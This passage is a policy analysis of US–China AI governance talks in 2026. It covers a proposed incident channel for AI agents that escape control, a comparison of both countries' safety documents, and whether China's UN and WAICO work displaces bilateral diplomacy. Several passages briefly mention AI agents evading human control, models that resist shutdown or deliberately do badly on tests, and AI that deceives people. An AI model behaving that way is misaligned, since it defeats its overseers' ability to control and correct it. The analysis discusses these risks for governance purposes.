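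United Daily News reported that the dialogue would meet again on 27 November and that both governments had confirmed the date. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th, so the talks may have taken place quietly or been postponed. By contrast, a Board of Trade that the two countries agreed to create after the May summit held its first meeting on 13 November, and its agricultural working group was about to start, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

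### The incident channel in practice

Neither government has published a definition of an incident or said which of the proposed definitions it prefers. The proposals range from any unauthorised access by an AI agent to serious physical harm. Under Bessent's plan, as EconoTimes reported it, each side would warn the other about its own models. The reported plan does not specify whether a government that finds a foreign agent in its networks could use the same line to ask for an explanation.

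It is also not known who answers, and the choice would affect what the channel is good for. A trade official could pass a message to the right minister but would struggle to explain a server log. A technical officer at a cybersecurity agency could explain the log but might not have the authority to say that an intrusion was accidental. Military officers would be best placed to stop a retaliation but are the least likely to describe their own systems to the other side. The governments may need more than one of these people on the line.

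No public report shows that either side has used the channel. It may not have been operating by mid-November, when an AFP article in The Straits Times said the two presidents would try to bring the idea closer to reality in Shenzhen. Public accounts of their meeting do not mention the channel opening. A successful exchange of warnings could remain secret, especially if it revealed a flaw that criminals might exploit, so the lack of reports does not show that the channel has failed. There is also no public evidence that it has prevented a crisis.

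AFP quoted an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called the hotline potentially a step in the right direction. He said it was unclear how either government would persuade the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. As in the power-grid case, the caller would need to give details the other side could check, but the two governments have not said what they would share.

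Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. The two armed forces already have a similar habit for ships and aircraft. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how the two sides had carried out their rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication, intended to avoid misunderstandings, had held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

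Those meetings let officers compare a close encounter with a written rule and complain if the other side broke it, though they don't guarantee that a frightened pilot will behave sensibly. The AI channel has no published rule that officials could use this way. The two governments could start by running an exercise twice a year in which one side reports an invented escape of an AI agent and the other tries to identify it. They would soon learn whether the person answering could reach a developer on a weekend.

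### What their own documents have in common

If the dialogue becomes regular, officials will need topics on which they can make progress. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for these in 44 documents, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents in the original and marked every passage about a type of risk or a way of governing AI. This gave 430 quotations, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed any differences until they agreed.

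They counted overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was agreement with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Their main results were:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
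| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two governments agree most strongly on ordinary product safety, which does not fit Bessent's agenda very well. Both want AI systems to do their job and users to know something about how they work. They could discuss this without much embarrassment, but that would not settle how to handle a model that evades human control. There is some concern about such models in the Chinese documents, but much more in the American ones.

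Testing before release, a main item on Bessent's agenda, falls in the moderate group. Both countries' documents call for evaluations and common standards, but their tests often measure different things. American documents on biological and chemical weapons focus on how much an AI model helps someone beyond what they could already find on the internet. CAICT put hazardous chemicals under illegal content, a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to provide a recipe for a poison but helps a user fix each failed step might pass a test for forbidden content and fail one that measures how much further the user gets. If Chinese and American testers gave the same model to volunteers and compared their methods, they could find such differences without showing each other its weights.

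The two sides could also discuss the theft of model weights, since documents from both countries call for protecting them. The discussion would be awkward because American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing from American laboratories, but the two sides could at least compare ways of stopping criminals. The weak overlap on disclosing information is more worrying, because the incident channel will depend on companies promptly reporting problems to their governments.

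The study has limits as a guide to what the governments will accept. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the Geneva meeting, and finished analysing them that June. Nine American executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, or 85 percent:

161 ÷ 189 ≈ 0.85

Many of the American quotations came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, as the paper acknowledges. Almost half of the Chinese quotations came from companies, whose views are not a government's negotiating position. The paper also relied on discussion among its researchers and did not formally measure how consistently different people would mark the same passages.

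The study deliberately excludes international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people. This was sensible, because governments often promise more abroad than at home. But it means the study shows where officials could have a useful conversation, not what either side would concede. China has since added tests for loss of control, so the gap in concern between the two countries may be smaller than in 2024.

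### Does Beijing mean it?

Some Americans believe that none of this will matter because China is not negotiating in good faith. According to the ChinaFile contributor who discusses the May summit, critics say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military talks and arms control, and will use AI talks for show while complaining about export controls. The contributor accepts that this may be true, and adds that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats, not technical experts, led the Chinese team in Geneva.

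The complaint about export controls is well supported. China raised them in Geneva, and its negotiators objected to trade restrictions again in the call on 6 November. But Beijing has hardly hidden this aim. Wang and Zhu listed the misuse of export controls among the topics for the talks four months before they began. Many Chinese officials see the controls as part of the AI problem, just as the American delegation saw surveillance as part of it. Wanting the restrictions lifted is also compatible with wanting to avoid an accidental war.

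Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting in November, but Xi still met Trump and asked for cooperation on AI risks. This fits less well with the strong version of the charge, that China talks only to contest the controls, because the new rules would have been a natural moment to suspend the talks. However, Xi was also hosting a regional summit and had a trade truce to protect, so his willingness to meet is weak evidence on its own of China's aims on AI.

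The charge that the talks are for show is harder to answer. The contributor replies that rapid advances in AI since Geneva have made China more attentive to its dangers, and that the two countries reached a limited agreement in Lima. The first point is reasonable, and Chinese experts' work on frontier risks supports it. The Lima agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a government that wanted only to look responsible could have made the same promise.

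After the Geneva talks, Geopolitechs reported distrust on both sides. American experts wondered whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while Chinese companies and officials had little confidence that Washington would or could regulate AI. Some Chinese experts thought China was ahead on regulation because its companies had to label AI-generated content and assess their models' safety, whereas American developers mostly made voluntary promises. Bessent has since said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A Chinese sceptic could conclude from that remark, and from Trump's reluctance to define a guardrail, that Washington wanted talks for show.

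As a modest test of both governments, the ChinaFile contributor suggests that they work together on screening synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and refuse or investigate any that match. Screening would make it harder for someone to turn a model's advice into a weapon. The two governments could agree on a list of sequences and on which customers need extra checks without discussing their most advanced AI models. They could also place harmless decoy orders to see whether companies catch them.

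The most convincing evidence of good faith on frontier AI would be a warning that embarrassed the government that sent it. If Beijing told Washington, before American investigators found out, that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI agent, the talks would be difficult to call a performance. The same would be true if Washington reported an American failure to Beijing.

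## Whether one route displaces the other

Critics worry that China's work at the UN and in the Global South displaces efforts to reduce AI risk with the United States, but there is little public evidence that it does. Senior officials do have limited time, and a government that has just founded a 38-member organization may feel less need to agree on anything difficult with Washington. Trade and export controls have taken time away from safety in the bilateral talks, but no public account describes Beijing refusing a safety measure because it preferred to pursue it at the UN.

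### Three hypotheses

The substitution hypothesis is that each route uses up something the other needs. This could be the time of the few officials who understand AI, or the pressure on China to show that it takes the risks seriously, which a UN resolution might relieve. If the hypothesis is right, more UN activity should mean less bilateral activity.

If the routes are complements, work on one makes the other more productive. The two governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident and take that definition to the UN, and a UN scientific report could give their officials a neutral text to start from. In that case, activity on both routes should rise and fall together.

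If China is hedging, it is building up the UN route because it cannot rely on Washington. It would still have a forum if the bilateral talks failed, and if they continued, having many supporters would help it hold out for better terms. It would therefore keep building up the UN route even when the talks were going well.

| Hypothesis | When Washington is willing to talk | When talks break down |
|---|---|---|
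| Substitution | China holds back, or says the matter belongs at the UN | UN work expands |
| Complement | China takes part and carries the results to wider forums | UN work slows |
| Hedge | China takes part but keeps building other forums | UN work continues or expands |

China's behaviour when Washington is willing to talk is better evidence of whether China uses UN forums as a substitute for bilateral talks or as a hedge. Its behaviour after talks break down is poor evidence, because plenty of UN activity would be expected in either case.

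### The timing

One rough test is to count both the multilateral steps China led or took itself and its official agreements and exchanges on AI with Washington.

| Period | Months | China's multilateral steps | Bilateral steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 – May 2024 | 8 | 1: Global AI Governance Initiative | 2: agreement to hold talks, Geneva meeting |
| June 2024 – April 2026 | 23 | 4: capacity-building resolution, national action plan, Group of Friends, global action plan with the WAICO proposal | 1: nuclear statement |
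| May – November 2026 | 7 | 3: WAICO signing, ratification, first meeting | 4: agreement to talk, September exchange, agreement on the dialogue and incident channel, Shenzhen meeting |

The number of steps per month was:

Multilateral: 1 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.13, then 4 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.17, then 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43

Bilateral: 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, then 1 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.04, then 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.57

Multilateral activity rose a little between the first and second periods while bilateral activity almost stopped, as expected under the substitution hypothesis. Both rose sharply in 2026, which fits the complement hypothesis and is compatible with hedging.

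Moving one event into the first period changes the result. The General Assembly adopted the capacity-building resolution only seven weeks after the Geneva meeting, so China must have done much of the work on it before anyone knew there would be no second round. Counting the resolution in the first period gives multilateral rates of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 for that period and 3 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.13 for the second. Both routes then slow down during the freeze, and the apparent evidence for substitution disappears. The count also gives a signing ceremony the same weight as a summit.

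WAICO's timing is similarly ambiguous. Governments signed the agreement two months after Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue, and China kept both the organization and the dialogue. This counts against the strict view that one route replaces the other. But China had proposed WAICO a year earlier, during the freeze, and a government that has spent a year recruiting members will seldom cancel the signing because relations with a rival have improved.

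Bilateral talks also depended on the United States. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, notes that Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office and that the United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. The essay, apparently written before the May 2026 summit, warned that a bilateral framework might not emerge under this administration. One did emerge, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and American officials began to take the dangers more seriously. China had not cut back its work at the UN or on WAICO beforehand, so that work is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to talks.

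Bessent gave another American reason for the talks in May. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told CNBC that he did not think the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead in AI. An American lead does not depend on how many resolutions China sponsors.

Advances in AI and American policy can also strengthen both routes at once without either route helping the other. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to restrict access for foreign nationals, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, 16 days before the WAICO signing. More capable models had given Washington and Beijing a reason to talk. The controls may also have given other countries a reason to want a non-American supplier, though most of the signatories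 had probably decided to sign by then.

### The people on each route

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, works on both routes. He signed the WAICO agreement in July, and on 23 October he said that China and the United States should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 13 November he asked American visitors in Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties for more cooperation on AI. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, adds that he objected to treating such subjects as matters of security and politics. His October remark roughly fits the complement hypothesis, because he wanted the two countries to start work on rules for everyone, but no joint text had followed by late November.

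Below him, the teams seem mostly separate. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin received the diplomats who signed the agreement after the July ceremony, while Vice Premier He Lifeng's economic team leads the AI talks with Bessent. Even in Geneva, where the Foreign Ministry did lead, it put its North America department in charge rather than the department that handles AI governance.

With separate teams, work on one route is less likely to take time from the other, which is evidence against displacement. But the separation also makes it harder for the routes to help each other. The officials who heard Zambia and Pakistan explain what they need may not be present when Chinese and American officials define an incident. Neither government has published a full list of the AI experts it sends, so a few badly overworked technical specialists may still be advising both teams.

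The overlap is much greater among scholars. Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, was the official adviser on AI governance to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. It has also written research with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. According to China Focus, the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, the day before Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in the same city. Participants, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, discussed AI systems that deceive people. The World AI Conference, a big event designed to promote China's global role, coincided with this meeting on a serious risk and probably made it easier to gather participants.

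According to the essay, these expert exchanges grew during the freeze between the governments because private foundations paid for many of them without needing diplomatic approval. In its account, the results seldom reach American policymakers, because Congress and the White House mostly listen to think tanks that specialise in security competition. UN diplomacy evidently did not draw people away from the unofficial talks, but it could still have done so for the official ones.

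### What took up the time

In Geneva in May 2024, China both praised the UN's role and objected to export controls. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an analysis published later that year, adds that China resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from the controls. The governments have not published minutes, so outsiders cannot tell how long each subject took, but an argument over chips can take much longer than a statement of support for the UN. The participants who later complained to the Los Angeles Times about the meeting spoke of export controls, which China would surely have raised even if it had never sponsored a UN resolution.

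In the September 2026 consultations between China and the United States, AI was crowded out mainly by trade. Global Times reported that the talks covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short, so the two governments planned to discuss specific AI questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

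The same could easily happen again. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy. They would then have results to announce and some more trust, but would still lack a definition of an incident.

Access for developing countries does not appear to have displaced safety in the bilateral talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, described three possible subjects for November. One was how to classify and grade risks, including what behaviour would count as a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents governments should report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if they fail to do so. The last was that China should participate fully in discussions of AI and that more countries should be heard. The list did not include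 training places or cheap computing power. Beijing has not published an official agenda, as Xiao Qian complains, and a state-linked account has reasons to make China's position look serious. Still, if the list is a fair guide, most of the agenda concerned safety.

Access competes with safety in the multilateral forums, and governments put access first at the UN's July Dialogue. But the statement from the World AI Conference that month still supported guardrails for frontier models and defined limits for AI agents, according to Financial Express. A crowded agenda in Geneva or Shanghai may weaken what those forums produce, but it does not stop Chinese officials from discussing an escaped AI agent with Americans in New York.

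### Has WAICO made Washington more suspicious?

WAICO could damage the bilateral talks, even without taking up officials' time, if it convinced American officials that China was assembling a bloc against them. At its first meeting, an Iranian diplomat, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, told the other members that the United States and Israel had used AI in a war against Iran that killed 168 pupils at a primary school, Tehran Times reported. Although China did not make the accusation, an American negotiator who read it would find it hard to see WAICO as a neutral body for training and standards.

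The bilateral talks have not suffered in any obvious way. Washington agreed to the incident channel ten weeks after the WAICO signing, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen 13 days after China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had just invited the United States to join WAICO. Trump still opposed global rules on AI, but his administration had rejected them before WAICO existed.

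The American debate in May also centred on chip controls. The experts whom Domino Theory cited disagreed about whether safety talks should come with tighter or looser controls, and the article does not mention WAICO or the UN, though WAICO was only a proposal at the time. Suspicion could still make American officials less willing to share test results, and outsiders would not notice because officials would not announce what they had withheld.

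### How outsiders read Beijing's motives

Most of the American analysts discuss talks with China in terms of chip controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls for the Biden administration, told Politico that China sees Washington's desire for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. He would therefore combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls. Paul Triolo thinks that publicly framing China's progress as illicit makes technical dialogue harder. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, because the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI.

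Project Syndicate gives a broader American explanation, which it calls "politics first". Like Geopolitechs, it says Chinese leaders saw the Geneva talks mainly as part of relations with the United States. It also cites the Communist Party's insistence on controlling how people discuss AI, and says many Chinese experts considered American concern about AI risks disingenuous, or a way to lock China into second place. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interprets China's activity at the UN as an effort to weaken American leadership.

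MIRI is more trusting and reads Chinese statements since 2017 as showing a consistent willingness to coordinate. It cites, for example, a January 2025 speech at Davos in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries could end in disaster and called for rules made under the UN. So at least some Chinese leaders who talk about the UN also warn about the dangers of a race, much as many Western safety researchers do.

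MIRI also cites a September 2026 document from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, that covers models that resist shutdown or deliberately do badly on tests. This is better evidence of real concern than a speech at Davos, because a standards body writes largely for Chinese companies and has less reason to impress foreigners. The document does not show that China would accept limits agreed with Washington. MIRI also has a stake in whether China would accept them, since the international limits it campaigns for would need Chinese consent.

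European commentary focuses more on institutions. SESEC, the European standards project, describes WAICO as part of China's long effort to build its own system of governance. Citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az reports in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* that China invited the European Commission to join WAICO in October 2026, although the EU had already joined the American-led Pax Silica. The invitation suggests that China wants WAICO to extend beyond developing countries, or at least wants to be seen making the offer.

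Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks Xi is courting Trump to prevent further export controls. She does not cite AI safety as a motive. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes her and points to Xi's unusual decision to greet Trump at the airport, days after the new chip rules.

Commentators in developing countries focus on what China is offering. The analysts cited by India's Financial Express believe China wants to write rules and give poorer countries an alternative to American chips, cloud services and models. They mention its training places and inexpensive open models. India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO, so its press has no obvious reason to flatter China. Tehran Times is more enthusiastic and says WAICO could reshape the global order by putting fair access first. Iran is under American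 sanctions and needs such an organization more than most countries do.

The unflattering readings of Beijing's motives do not make displacement more likely. If Beijing's main aim is to loosen the chip controls, it has to keep talking to Washington. It may waste the meetings arguing about chips, but it will want to hold them. If it also wants to lead the Global South, it will keep up its UN work however the talks are going. With both motives, Beijing would hedge by pursuing both routes. MIRI's reading is closer to the complement hypothesis. None of these analysts names a bilateral safety measure that China gave up for a UN forum.

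### Observations that would tell them apart

Beijing's response to a specific American offer would be the most revealing evidence. For example, Washington could propose a joint exercise of the incident channel every six months. If Beijing replied that the UN or WAICO had to discuss incidents first, that would be strong evidence that it was using those forums in place of bilateral talks. If it agreed but asked for chip licences in return, it would be bargaining, and its support elsewhere might help it hold out for better terms. If it accepted the offer and proposed a similar exercise to WAICO's members, that would suggest it saw the two routes as complementary.

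Tracking wording agreed in the bilateral talks would also help show whether one route displaces the other. If the two governments negotiated a definition of an incident and it then appeared in a joint draft at the UN in 2027, the bilateral talks would clearly have contributed to the UN process. If WAICO instead wrote its own definition that was incompatible with the bilateral one, China would seem more likely to be keeping its options open.

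Delegation lists and officials' schedules could show whether China has too few specialists to pursue both routes. The second UN Dialogue is due in May 2027. If China postponed a meeting with American officials that spring because its specialists were preparing for the Dialogue, critics who say the UN route displaces bilateral talks would have the direct evidence they lack. Their case would be weaker if the same specialists attended both meetings and reused their work.

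The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, Ng reports, and its collapse could also halt the AI talks. If China's UN activity then fell, that would suggest it had depended on the bilateral work. A rise would fit both substitution and hedging, and observers could not tell which until the talks resumed. If China then cut back at the UN, it had probably been using the UN as a substitute for Washington, but if it carried on at the same pace, it was probably hedging.
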